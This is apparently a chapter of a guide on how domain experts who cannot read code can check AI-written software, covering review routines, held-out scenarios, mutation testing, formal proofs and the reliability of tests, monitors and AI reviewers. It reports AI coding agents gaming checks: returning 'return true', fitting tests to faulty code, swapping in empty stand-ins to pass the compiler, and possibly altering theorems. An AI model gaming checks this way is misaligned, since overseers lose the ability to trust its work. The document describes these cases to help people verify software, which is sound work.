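These are again self-reports, and the professionals may have described their habits too favourably. Still, the pattern fits the marketing surveys, where people who knew that the AI made mistakes could not reliably find them. In a further analysis, Fawzy and colleagues found that people who did more coding without AI checked more often. A domain expert who doesn't program can't develop the habit of checking in the same way, so her organisation has to give her a checking routine that uses her domain knowledge.

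### A review routine for domain experts

The routine below is based on these findings, but none of the studies tested it as a whole. An organisation that adopts it should therefore plant a few errors to see whether its experts find them. The example is the hotel's refund program, but the routine would work equally well for a nurse checking a medication schedule.

1. **Write down the expected result first.** The manager works out each refund from the hotel's terms before she sees the program's figure, just as the payroll officer does for her costliest cases.

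2. **Use concrete cases.** Each case should have a date, a time and an amount, as a guest's complaint would. Real cancellations from last year are a good source, because the manager can also look up what the hotel paid at the time.

3. **Include the extremes.** Besides trying the boundary cases in the specification, the manager should sort a month's refunds by amount and look at the largest and smallest. Unusual dates deserve a case too. Clocks in Europe go back on Sunday, 25 October 2026, so a guest who cancels at 3.30 p.m. on the Saturday before a Monday stay is 47.5 hours early by the clock but 48.5 hours early in fact. The hotel has to decide which of these counts.

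4. **Look for what is missing.** People are bad at noticing omissions, so the manager needs a list that doesn't come from the program. If the booking system shows 212 cancellations for September and the program has processed 205, she looks up the other seven. She also goes through the hotel's rates and types of guest and checks that there is at least one case for each.

5. **Have a second person do the same separately.** In *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025), four people inspected a prototype for usability problems. Together they found 72, but individually they found only between 22% and 47% of these. The true shares may be lower, since the 72 include only problems that at least one of them noticed. Usability is a different matter from correct refunds, but the case for a second pair of eyes is similar. The second person should have a different job, such as accounting, because people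 with the same background may overlook the same things, as the ten marketing professionals did.

6. **Record every disagreement and how it ended.** This includes disagreements between the two reviewers and cases where the manager turned out to be wrong.

For a €200 booking with check-in at 3 p.m. on Friday, the manager's sheet might look like this:

| Case | Manager's refund | Program's refund | Outcome |
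|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels on Monday at noon | €200 | €200 | Agreed |
| Cancels on Wednesday at 10 a.m. | €200 | €100 | Program wrong |
| Cancels on Thursday at 8 p.m. | €100 | €100 | Agreed |
| Cancels on Friday at 9 a.m. | €100 | €0 | Program wrong |
| Non-refundable rate, cancels on Monday | €0 | €200 | Specification incomplete |

The last column determines what happens next. If the program is wrong, the agent has to correct it, and the case becomes a permanent scenario that every later version must pass. If the specification is incomplete, the manager has to settle the rule before anyone changes the code. If she was wrong, the sheet should include the reason, so the next reviewer doesn't report the same error.

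## Gathering evidence with tests and proofs

The hotel manager's refund sheet has only five cases, and somebody has to go through them again whenever the agent changes the program. A computer can repeat them in a second and run thousands more that no manager has time to work out. It can also check whether the tests would detect an error, and sometimes it can check a proof that a rule holds for every possible booking. Someone who can't read code can request all of this work and check part of each method, though she can't judge most of the work directly.

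### Scenarios the agent cannot see

An agent that can see a test may find a way to pass it without solving the problem. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, recounts that early on, agents at StrongDM, the access management company, took shortcuts such as "return true", which makes a program return "true" whatever the input. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, describes agents that write tests to fit the existing program and then change both.

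In February 2026, McCarthy, StrongDM's technology chief, described how the team checks software when people neither write nor review the code. The team writes scenarios describing what users should be able to do, often storing them outside the codebase, and an AI system judges the results. Much of the software itself contains AI, so the same request can produce different results each time and a single run proves little. The team therefore measures "satisfaction", the share of all runs that would probably satisfy the user.

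An average like this can hide a serious fault. Suppose the team runs 50 scenarios 20 times each, and the AI judge accepts 970 of the 1,000 runs, a score of 97%. Twenty of the 30 failures could still come from a single scenario that failed every time, such as the one that checks whether a dismissed employee loses her access. A buyer should ask for the result of each scenario and ask how often a person has checked the AI's verdicts.

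To run thousands of scenarios an hour, StrongDM had agents build imitations of six services that its product works with, including Slack and Google Drive. A run against an imitation is good evidence only if the real service behaves the same way. Willison had seen a demonstration, and in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (2026) he compares the held-out scenarios to an outside testing team, which is expensive but very effective. He finds it remarkable that anyone would build security software from unreviewed code. He also has doubts about the cost, since McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI (roughly $20,000 a month). McCarthy publishes neither a satisfaction score nor a count of errors that reached customers, so outsiders can't tell how well the method works.

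The hotel can keep a small set of held-out scenarios in a spreadsheet. Each row contains a booking, a cancellation time and the correct refund. A short program runs each scenario through the refund software and compares the result with the correct refund. Fowler (2026), in *Recent Changes*, summarises a similar proposal by Matteo Vaccari, who would store as data the tests that people rely on, because data is easier to protect from a coding agent than test code. An outsider can inspect the program once, and the manager can then add rows without help.

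She can test the arrangement herself by logging in with the agent's account and confirming that she can't open the spreadsheet. If she changes one correct refund from €200 to €201, the next report should show exactly one new failure. If everything still passes, the short program isn't comparing the results with her figures.

However, held-out scenarios become less useful as the agent learns their details. An agent that receives the full details of every failure will eventually have seen much of the spreadsheet and can fit the program to it. With 60 scenarios, the hotel could use 40 for feedback and keep 20 for deciding whether to release, replacing any of the 20 whose details the agent has seen.

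### What a clean run proves

Passing tests are evidence about untested cases only if the tested ones are a fair sample. Suppose the hotel draws 300 cancellations at random from its records and the program gets every refund right. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 correct refunds in a row would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 4.9%, so the true rate is probably lower. In general, after n independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound p on the failure rate follows from

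(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n.

For 300 runs, the bound is about 1%. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs.

The hotel had 212 cancellations in September. At that pace, a 1% failure rate means about two wrong refunds a month, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 means about one every four years. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the hotel would need to check 30,000 cancellations. That is nearly twelve years' worth, and working out the correct refunds by hand, at two minutes each, would take 1,000 hours. The hotel could do this only with an automatic source of correct answers and far more bookings than it has.

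If one of the 300 refunds is wrong, the bound rises to about 1.6%. After the agent repairs the program, the hotel needs 300 new cases to claim 1%, because the agent has fitted the program to the old ones. Strictly speaking, the count starts again after every change to the software. Running 30 bookings ten times each isn't the same as running 300 different bookings.

Neither bound shows that the program handles unusual inputs correctly. Suppose one cancellation in 5,000 involves the night when the clocks change, and the program gets all of these wrong. These errors add only 0.02 percentage points to the failure rate, and a random sample of 300 has a 6% chance of including one. A sample of 30,000 would almost certainly include several, but it would probably miss a situation that arises once in 100,000 cancellations. The formula also gives every failure equal weight, although a rare one may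 be more serious, such as an error when a wedding party cancels 80 rooms.

Hostile inputs are a bigger problem because an attacker doesn't choose them at random. If a guest discovers that cancelling twice within a second gets him two refunds, he can do it with every booking. Nobody tried this last year, so no sample of last year's records, however large, will contain it.

### Checking a rule on invented inputs

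Property-based testing looks for cases that rarely or never appear in the records. Someone states a rule that must hold for every input, like the minimum-pay rule for the warehouse, and a computer generates inputs that might break it. For the hotel, these might include a booking for one cent, a stay over a leap day and a cancellation at the exact moment of check-in. Nobody has to work out the correct refund in each case, because the computer only checks whether the result breaks the rule. When it finds a violation, it keeps simplifying the input as long as the rule still fails, so that people have a short example to review.

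The rule has to be strict enough to expose the error. The hotel's faulty program counts back from midnight instead of check-in, but it would pass both of those rules because it never refunds more than the price and never gives a guest less for cancelling earlier. It would fail a rule that anyone who cancels at least 48 hours before 3 p.m. on the day of arrival gets the full price back. The computer might simplify the failing case to a €1 booking cancelled exactly 48 hours before check-in, for which the program refunds 50 cents.

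Ten thousand passes in such a test do not give a failure rate for real use, because the computer invents bookings that guests seldom make. The manager can read the rule and ask to see twenty of the invented bookings. If they are all two-night stays in June, the computer tried too narrow a range of bookings.

### An older program as the test oracle

A program that already does the job can supply the correct answers for tests. The payroll example relied on this. Bun, which runs JavaScript programs and has more than 22 million downloads a month, is a much larger case. In May 2026 its creator had AI agents translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had affected Bun. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that up to 64 agents at a time translated 535,496 lines of Zig in eleven days, for about $165,000 at list prices.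 These are Sumner's own figures, and he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the AI model. Separately, Willison (2026) found the new version in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

The agents could compare each piece of new code with the old, and they could run the tests that Bun had accumulated over the years. These tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on the new version too. On one operating system, the tests made 1,386,826 checks. Sumner accepted the translation only when all the tests passed, with none skipped or deleted, and he confirmed by hand that they were really running.

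The translation still introduced 19 known errors, all of which the team has since repaired. One arose because Rust omits certain checks from the version meant for users, and a necessary step was inside such a check. The feature worked in the version programmers use to find errors but failed in the one for users, so an organisation should test the exact version it will run. Another error cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached that limit.

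The formula 3/n doesn't apply to the 1.39 million passes, because programmers wrote the checks to cover particular features and the agents kept working until all of them passed. If it did apply, it would give a failure rate below 1 in 460,000. Sumner's team later added fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to make it fail. After 100 billion runs, this had led to about 15 proposed corrections.

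StrongDM had a comparable reference only for its imitation services, which had to work with the publicly available software that connects to the real services. For its own product it relied on scenarios and an AI judge. Sumner still read much of the new code himself, comparing it with the old, and monitored the agents' work. At one stage the agents got code past the compiler by replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins, and he had to tell the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds. The Bun port is strong evidence that an existing oracle is valuable, but it doesn't show that Sumner could have done without reading the code.

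If the hotel has an older program, the manager can run the old and new programs on last year's 2,500 or so cancellations and explain the differences, as the payroll clerk does. But this comparison can't check features the old program never had, and it misses any mistake carried over from the old program to the new one. Bun's translation, for example, carried over a counting error from the Zig version.

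### Testing the tests

A set of tests can pass because the software is right or because the tests are too weak to reveal its faults. *Before You Scale AI-Written Testing* (2026) compared tests that AI agents wrote from full specifications with tests they wrote from one-line acceptance criteria. The evaluators couldn't tell which set was stronger from the number of tests, the quality of the test code or the fact that they passed. They had to run both sets on versions of the software with known faults, and in that comparison the full specifications gave no advantage.

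Mutation testing automates this. A tool makes one small change to the program, such as replacing "at least 48" with "more than 48", and runs all the tests. The tests have caught the seeded fault if at least one of them fails. The tool then restores the program and tries another change. The mutation score is the share of changes that the tests caught.

Mutation testing is a much more demanding check than code coverage, which measures the share of the program's lines that the tests run. Floyd's *Your Tests Pass. So What?* shows that a test can run every line of a function without detecting any fault in it. In its main example, a passing set of tests caught one planted fault in ten and missed a discount that had turned into a surcharge. In *Critiquing tests* (ploeh blog, 2026), the programmer Mark Seemann treats high coverage as the minimum for AI-written tests. He points out that mutation testing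 is slow because the tool repeats all the tests for every change it makes to the code. With 2,000 changes and tests that take three minutes, it would need 100 hours of computing.

The hotel's refund program illustrates the score's uses and limits. Suppose the agent writes four tests for its faulty midnight version, using a €200 booking for a Friday. The expected refunds are €200 at 00:00 on Wednesday, €100 at 00:01 on Wednesday, €100 at 00:00 on Friday and €0 at 00:01 on Friday. The manager's sheet has four cases, with refunds of €200 on Monday at noon and Wednesday at 10 a.m., and €100 on Thursday at 8 p.m. and Friday at 9 a.m. The table shows how the agent's tests do on the midnight version and how the manager's cases do on the corrected program.

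| Change to the program | Agent's tests | Manager's cases |
|---|---|---|
| "At least 48 hours" becomes "more than 48" | Caught | Missed |
| 48 becomes 47 | Caught | Missed |
| 48 becomes 49 | Caught | Missed |
| Half the price becomes double the price | Caught | Caught |
| "At least 0 hours" becomes "more than 0" | Caught | Missed |
| The half refund continues for an extra hour | Caught | Missed |
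| A guest who cancels too late gets the full price | Caught | Missed |

The agent's tests score seven out of seven, although the program shortchanges every guest who cancels between midnight and 3 p.m. on the Wednesday. The tests specify the program's behaviour to the minute, but that behaviour is wrong. If somebody corrected the program to count from 3 p.m., two of the four tests would fail, and the agent might undo the correction to make them pass.

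The manager's cases are all correct, but they catch only one of the seven changes. Each missed change points to a case she hasn't considered, and someone can ask her about it in terms of the hotel, such as how much a guest gets back for cancelling at exactly 3 p.m. on the Friday. If she adds the refunds for 3 p.m. and 3.01 p.m. on both the Wednesday and the Friday, her cases catch all seven changes. In a larger program, some changes make no difference to any result, so the highest possible score may be slightly below 100%.

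Chen and Cheng (2026) explain in *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* why no such score can confirm a business rule. A machine can check the program and the tests against the specification, and the program against the tests, but Chen and Cheng leave it to people to judge whether the specification fits the world. They keep this division in their own project, even though it has about 1,300 generated tests and 28 automatic checks that can block a change.

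### What a proof leaves to read

A formal proof can do what no number of tests can, which is to cover every input. It requires a theorem, meaning a mathematically precise statement about the program. For the hotel, part of the theorem might be:

for every booking b and every time t, if t is at least 48 hours before arrival(b), then refund(b, t) = price(b).

A person or an AI system then supplies the steps of the proof, and a separate program, the proof checker, confirms that each step follows. Nobody has to trust whoever found the proof, because the checker rejects a wrong one. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a collection of such tasks, divides a verified program into a specification, an implementation and the material for the proof. The proof covers hostile inputs if the theorem does, so the method suits small, critical parts of a program, such as the rules about who may see wages.

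The checker can confirm that the code satisfies the theorem without anyone reading the code, but someone still has to read the theorem and the definitions it uses. The theorem above depends on the definition of "arrival(b)". If the agent has defined it as midnight on the day of arrival, the checker will accept a valid proof that the faulty program satisfies the theorem.

AI systems have become good at supplying missing proof steps. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best model could restore them in about 89% of a set of programs written in Dafny, a language with a built-in checker. Writing and proving whole projects is harder. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents 43 projects based on real software and required them to write the code and prove that it met every specification. The best agent completed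 27 projects, and ten were not completed by any agent tested.

One theorem in Vero, about a simple bank program, states that for every account number and every ledger, if the account doesn't exist yet, its balance is zero immediately after the program creates it. A program that also emptied everybody else's account would satisfy this theorem, so another is needed to exclude it. The number grows quickly, and Vero has 2,705 specifications for 743 functions. People had reviewed them all by hand, yet errors remained in the specifications and the reference programs. Ye and colleagues found some of these errors by also letting agents prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that a reference program was wrong. This method doesn't reveal a specification that demands too little, because such a specification only makes the program easier to prove correct.

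In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often "verified" code has a meaningful theorem behind it. They reproduced another team's published method with Claude Opus 4.7 on 164 short exercises. The Dafny checker accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those made no promise about their result. For these, the checker had proved things such as that the program would finish, but not that its answer was right. Only 1.9% had a promise that referred to a separately defined specification. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge that the other promises may still be meaningful, and they blame the way people report such results, not the method itself.

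Their own system accepts a program only if its promise refers to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of exercises and 14.8% on another. If the tools and tests were sound, the theorems for these programs did not express what the exercises required. In one of their examples, a program should return the largest number in a list. The theorem only requires that the result not be negative, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes.

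The manager can test a theorem without understanding the notation, much as the payroll officer tested the minimum-pay rule. A specialist tells her which refunds on her sheet the theorem allows. If these include €100 for the guest who cancels on Wednesday at 10 a.m., the theorem is wrong. Vempaty and colleagues recommend an automated version of this check. She can also ask for a list of everything the proof assumes, and have someone other than the agent run the checker on a fresh copy. Ye and colleagues do both in their evaluation, because an agent could otherwise alter the theorem or add a convenient assumption. But a sound proof of the refund rule doesn't show that the booking system passes on the right arrival date.

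### Martin's case for not reading, and Seemann's reply

Robert C. Martin, who wrote the well-known programming book *Clean Code*, announced on 23 July 2026 that his strategy was to "not read any of the code written by my agents", because he could not otherwise benefit from their productivity. He said he had very high confidence in the code because it had to get past unit tests, Given-When-Then scenarios, mutation testing and many other constraints. Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026) quotes him comparing AI-written code to a compiler's output, which he doesn't review either. The comparison is weak because, as explained earlier, a request to an agent leaves much unspecified. Martin's scenarios fill in some of this, but only for the cases he or his agents thought of.

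Martin has since retreated somewhat, though not necessarily to reading the code. According to *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* (Goldsmith, 2026), he wrote on 19 August that controlling the agents was hard work that took all his engineering skill, although he barely looked at the code. In October, *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) reported that he had "walked back" his use of a harness, presumably the system of constraints around the agents.

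Seemann first responded to Martin's announcement by wondering how anyone could know that unread code was correct. He then conceded that reading had never been foolproof, since programmers overlook errors even in careful reviews. He thinks AI-driven development only has to do better than people did, and he sees no inherent barrier to that, though he does not claim it has happened yet. This is a change from January, when he was sceptical of having AI test AI-written code.

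Seemann is right that the fair comparison is with real reviewers, who miss a lot. But Martin has decades of experience choosing constraints and can read the code when something looks wrong. The hotel manager has neither advantage, though she can partly make up for this by paying a specialist to set up the tests, as long as she herself decides what the correct refunds are.

Seemann's remaining objection is about liability. Even if AI-written software had fewer errors than any other software, some of those errors would be serious, and courts would look for a person to hold responsible. He imagines a defendant who says that the AI wrote the bug, and a judge who replies that the defendant approved the release.

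## When tests, monitors and AI reviewers mislead

The defendant in Seemann's example would have to show what she relied on when she approved the release. If she can't read code, she relied mostly on other software: tests, monitors (programs that watch a running system and raise an alarm when something looks wrong) and reviewing agents (AI systems that check another AI system's work). Any of these can be wrong, and AI often wrote them too. The healthcare platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied, whose operator had no training in software engineering, shows how these checks can go wrong.

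### How the operator ran the platform

The operator did not design her process in advance. She added checks as things went wrong, and by the summer of 2026 a change went through six steps:

1. The coding agent reread a rulebook, the task lists and stored instructions, because it remembered nothing from earlier sessions.
2. The operator described the feature she wanted and approved or revised the agent's plan before it wrote any code.
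3. The change had to pass the project's tests.
4. A reviewing agent examined it in a new session, without access to the conversation in which the first agent had built it.
5. The operator tried the change in staging, a private copy of the platform.
6. The change went into use only if she approved it.

The system's design and file permissions kept the agents from ever accessing the live data. The operator could also have newly started agents run wider audits. For difficult decisions, she asked models from several companies the same question, and they answered without seeing one another's replies. When she confirmed a fault, an agent looked for similar ones elsewhere, and the lesson could become a new test or rule.

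Several of her checks misled her, even though she was wary of them. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. Her workflow included deliberately recreating a failure to confirm that the test for it would fail, much as mutation testing does.

### Four misleading signals

Several monitors watched the backups, but they checked only that intermediate steps had taken place, not that the practice had a backup it could use. For example, a monitor might confirm that a copying program started at 2 a.m. and left a file behind, even if that file was empty or locked with a password nobody had kept.

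An audit stopped running and produced no failure message. A clean audit doesn't produce one either, so someone who waits for alarms can't tell the two apart.

Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had sent a result. Suppose 100 checks are due, 90 report and 88 of those pass. The report shows

88 / 90 = 97.8%,

but only 88% of the checks due have produced evidence that all is well. Two have failed, and nobody knows about the other ten. The true pass rate could be anything from 88% to 98%. The figure becomes even more misleading when a fault also stops a check from reporting. If the two failing checks crash before they can send a result, the report rises to 88 / 88 = 100%, although nothing has improved.

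The most serious incident began when a monitor wrongly flagged legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly started an automatic repair, which disrupted the platform's operation. Suppose a payroll run takes 40 minutes and a monitor restarts anything still running after 30. The run never finishes, and every restart leads to another alarm. The false alarm did real damage because the monitor had permission to act on it, whereas an alarm alone would have taken up a few minutes of the operator's time.

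All four incidents involved things the operator could not see for herself, unlike the pages and workflows she tried in staging. She had only the software's reports, and she took them to mean more than they did.

### What the security comparison proves

Ferris and Bonilla also compared the operator's checks with four outside references that nobody had consulted while building the checks. Two were lists of common security risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The others were the CWE Top 25, a list of dangerous software weaknesses, and the relevant provisions of the HIPAA Security Rule. The existing checks covered 69 of the 84 items, or 82.1%.

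That is a respectable result for checks that grew out of incidents and reviews, but it means only that a check existed for each of the 69 items. A backup monitor that never checks a backup could count as coverage. The percentage also weights every item equally, although one of the 15 gaps might be enough to let an intruder in. Ferris and Bonilla say that the figure does not establish the platform's security. It also does not show that the agents would find such risks in unfamiliar territory, because the references are public and the models may have seen them in training.

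The case covers only one operator and one platform, and the researchers reconstructed it afterwards from two interviews and six months of project records. The operator had built both the system and its oversight, so she may have judged them too kindly, and the researchers could only partly check her account against the records. They had no comparison group, so they can't say whether her workflow reduced defects. The records also contain only failures that somebody eventually noticed, so they would not reveal a monitor that is still misleading her.

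### Tests that copy the fault

As in the hotel example, an agent may base its tests on faulty code. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much harm this does in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*. They asked 11 models to write tests for short programming tasks and counted a test as accurate if a correct program would pass it. When the models saw the task description and a correct program, 73.9% of their tests were accurate, compared with 47.1% when the program was faulty.

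With the description alone, the average was about 72%, almost as high as with a correct program. An organisation can therefore avoid most of this problem by having an agent write the tests from the specification, in a session where it can't see the code. The models produced any correct tests for only 41 of 993 examples from real projects. On those 41, their tests detected 13.5% of the bugs after the models saw correct code and 7.1% after they saw faulty code. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

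Newer agents still rely too heavily on their own tests. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 280 series of 20 requests taken from the histories of 140 open-source projects. Each request started from the code as the agent had left it after the previous request. Hidden tests graded every step, but the agent was never shown the results. Agents declared a request finished when their own tests passed, although passing those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake.

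On average, the agents ended 51% of the series with software that passed all the hidden tests. Requests that built on broken code failed about twice as often as those that built on sound code, and the agents eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the failures. Their main weakness was not noticing their own mistakes. When their earlier code had passed the hidden tests, they could build on it almost as well as on code written by people.

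The projects were all in Python, and many were small. AI had also written the requests, based on the original developers' tests. A payroll officer who tries each feature before requesting the next would catch some of these mistakes earlier.

### How often AI reviewers are right

A reviewing agent may not reliably catch what the builder's tests miss. Cuadron and Gupta had each of ten models judge 2,180 finished pieces of work, half of them wrong. Each wrong version was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. The reviewers could write and run tests, but they judged correctly only 53% of the time, and a reviewer that approved everything would have scored 50%. Seven models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong versions. The other three were stricter, but they rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones.

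Approval from such a reviewer only slightly lowers the risk of a fault. Suppose 10 of 100 changes are faulty, and a strict reviewer rejects 60% of the faulty changes and 50% of the sound ones, rates roughly in line with these results. It approves 4 faulty changes and 45 sound ones, so about 8% of the approved changes are faulty, compared with 10% before review.

Reviewers do better when they know what kind of fault to look for. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models had to check 89 of their own programs for security holes, all of which an automatic prover had already shown to be vulnerable. The models flagged 70 and missed the other 19 (21%). Because none of the programs were safe, the result doesn't show how often the models would raise false alarms.

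In two studies that used past changes to real projects, AI reviewers missed most of the known problems. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), tools including Claude Code, Codex and Devin Review identified about 40% of the issues drawn from human reviewers' comments. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine review systems on 174 changes that each contained a known defect, and the best system found about a third of the defects. Most of the nine used models older than the current ones. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the defects, although AI judges rated 78.0% of its comments as useful. A manager who can't read code would probably overrate such a tool, because she would see its comments but not the defects it missed.

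AI reviewers of chip designs had the opposite problem in *RTLReviewBench* (2026). They rarely missed a bug but routinely rejected correct designs. Because results vary so much between tasks, an organisation has to measure its own reviewing agent. It can use the seeded-fault exercise described earlier, preferably with its own past defects, because artificial faults in *RTLReviewBench* hid how many real bugs the reviewers missed.

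AI reviewers sometimes report bugs that don't exist. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues, in which AI critics caught more bugs than unaided people but also invented some. People working with a critic reported fewer invented bugs than the critic alone. A team that can't read code can't filter out invented bugs that way, so it should ask the agent to demonstrate each finding, for example by showing a timesheet that produces a wrong payslip. Some real security holes are hard to demonstrate safely, so the team should send those findings to someone outside the team who can read the code.

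### What a second reviewer adds

If one reviewer misses too much, the obvious remedy is to add another and stop a change whenever either of them objects. Suppose each misses 20% of the faults. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they miss exactly the same faults, both miss 20% and the second reviewer adds nothing. In between, the result depends on the correlation ρ between their misses:

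share missed by both = 0.2² + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.04 + 0.16ρ.

With a correlation of 0.3, about 9% of the faults get past both reviewers, and with 0.5, 12% do.

Figures in Song (2026), *When Does a Second Model Help?*, allow an estimate of this correlation. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 samples, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. A new session of the same model found 56 of the 150 errors, and GPT-5.4 found 64. The two reviewers missed 65 of the same errors, whereas independent reviewers with these detection rates would have missed about 54 in common. The difference implies a correlation of roughly 0.3.

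Together, the two different models found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The evidence is also fragile because it comes from a single-author preprint, only a third of the material was code, and a program matched the findings to the planted errors but no one audited the matches.

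Song's results are also relevant to the healthcare platform, where the builder and the reviewing agent both ran on Claude models. Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge that the two may have shared blind spots. Their reviewing agent started in a new session, but in Song's data, a review in a new session was not significantly better than a review in the original conversation. A repeated review in the same conversation was significantly worse than a review in a new session.

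Buying models from two companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

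Programs written by different agents show the same tendency. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which 27 people independently wrote the same missile-defence program and their versions often failed on the same inputs. This time, agents from several companies wrote 48 acceptable versions in three programming languages. In a million test cases, two or more versions failed together 429 times, although independent errors would have produced only about 115 shared failures.

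Many of the shared failures had one cause. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. A reviewer with the same misconception would accept the result.

Voting between versions still reduced errors. When three programs voted on each answer, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million. But a single bad version accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and such a version is easy to outvote. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested a wider set of 224 problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent errors would have allowed.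 That share was below 30% when all the programs came from the same model.

Voting among reviewers seems to help even less. In *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), various ways of combining code reviewers only matched the best single reviewer. The pattern was similar in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where 15 models answered legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

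The healthcare operator consulted models from several companies, read their separate recommendations and decided for herself instead of taking a vote. That is the better way to use such a council because agreement among the models proves little, and their disagreements are more useful for showing what to check, as with AI-drafted acceptance criteria.

A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If two reviewers each wrongly reject 20% of sound changes, and their errors are independent, at least one of them will reject 1 − 0.8² = 36% of those changes. With two of the strict reviewers from Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, the share could reach three quarters. A team that sees so many rejections will soon start overruling the reviewers.

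### What a report from outside adds

Information from someone who has tried the software may help more than another AI opinion. Cuadron and Gupta repeated their series of 20 requests, but after each failed request they told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the work. The average share of series that ended with working software rose from 51% to 59%. Once an agent had repaired a mistake, the next request was no more likely to fail than if the mistake had never happened. Starting a new session without telling the agent about the failure did not help.

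More detail made the message more effective. In trials with two of the models, naming the failing tests once worked about as well as repeating the bare rejection three times. A payroll officer can't name a failing test, but she can tell the agent that a loader with 42 hours of work and 8 hours of paid leave got $1,000 when he should have got $1,020. That probably serves the same purpose, though the experiment didn't test such reports.

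The repairs also caused a working feature to break at some point in 3% to 9% more of the series. After each repair, the team should rerun all the scenarios, not just the one that failed. The messages in the experiment came from hidden tests that covered every request, which is more than any payroll officer has time to check.

### Questions to ask of every check

Ferris and Bonilla draw four concerns from the incidents, and an organisation can turn them into questions about any test, monitor or reviewing agent. Someone who can't read code can answer most of these questions by experiment.

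*Does it observe the outcome?* For a backup, the outcome is that the practice could carry on working from the restored copy. Once a month, a technician can restore the latest backup on a machine that the agents can't reach, and the operator can look up ten appointments that she wrote down beforehand. A series of checks, each confirming that the previous one works, can stop where a person sees the outcome herself. A reviewing agent that only reads code is further from the outcome than one that runs the operator's scenarios, so she should ask which kind she has.

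Every check should leave a dated record, even when it finds nothing, so that people can tell whether it ran. A separate system can raise an alarm if, for example, the record of a nightly audit hasn't arrived by 7 a.m. To test the alarm, the operator has the audit switched off for one night without telling the people who would receive the alarm. For a reviewing agent, the record should show which files it opened and which tests it ran, and this has to come from the system's log, not the agent's own summary.

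*Are gaps visible?* The list of checks that are due must be kept separately from the results, because a list built from the results would omit any check that didn't run. With a separate list, the earlier report would read "88 passed, 2 failed, 10 missing", and the organisation can treat a missing result as a failure until someone explains it. The operator can test this by having one of the passing checks removed, which should change the report to 87 passed, 2 failed and 11 missing. An empty result, such as an audit that found no problems because it examined no records, should be treated the same way as a missing one and not counted as a pass.

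For its first month, a new monitor should only send messages, while the operator records which alarms were right. If most were false, the monitor isn't ready to trigger repairs. If nearly all were right, the operator might let it trigger one repair attempt, after which it must stop and call a person. That limit would have ended the repeated repairs on the healthcare platform after the first one.

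A reviewing agent with few false alarms can send changes back on its own, but its approval should not be enough to release a change. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiments, wrongly rejecting one in ten correct pieces of work reduced the share of completed projects by at most 2 percentage points, although rejecting half of them cancelled most of the benefit of review. Most of the reviewers in the same study approved more than three quarters of the faulty work.

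## Keeping the power to question, change and stop the software

Some faults will get past every test and reviewer. The organisation then has to find out why a result was wrong, have the program changed, and stop it doing more damage in the meantime. The organisation can lose any of these abilities without noticing, because it seldom needs them while the software works.

### Replaying a disputed payslip

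Suppose the warehouse's payroll program has been running for a year. An employee on $20 an hour complains that her payslip for two weeks shows $1,480 when she expected $1,500. She worked 30 hours, then a shift from 10 p.m. on Saturday to 6 a.m. on Sunday, and then another 36 hours, which is the night-shift case on the payroll officer's list of boundary cases. The new week starts at midnight, so she worked 32 hours in the first week and 42 in the second. The payroll officer can see that the employee is right but can't tell why the program got her pay wrong.

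To find the cause, somebody has to run the program again exactly as it ran on the day. Such a replay requires records of five things:

- the inputs as the program received them, including clock times that somebody has since corrected;
- the exact version of the software, with any components from other suppliers;
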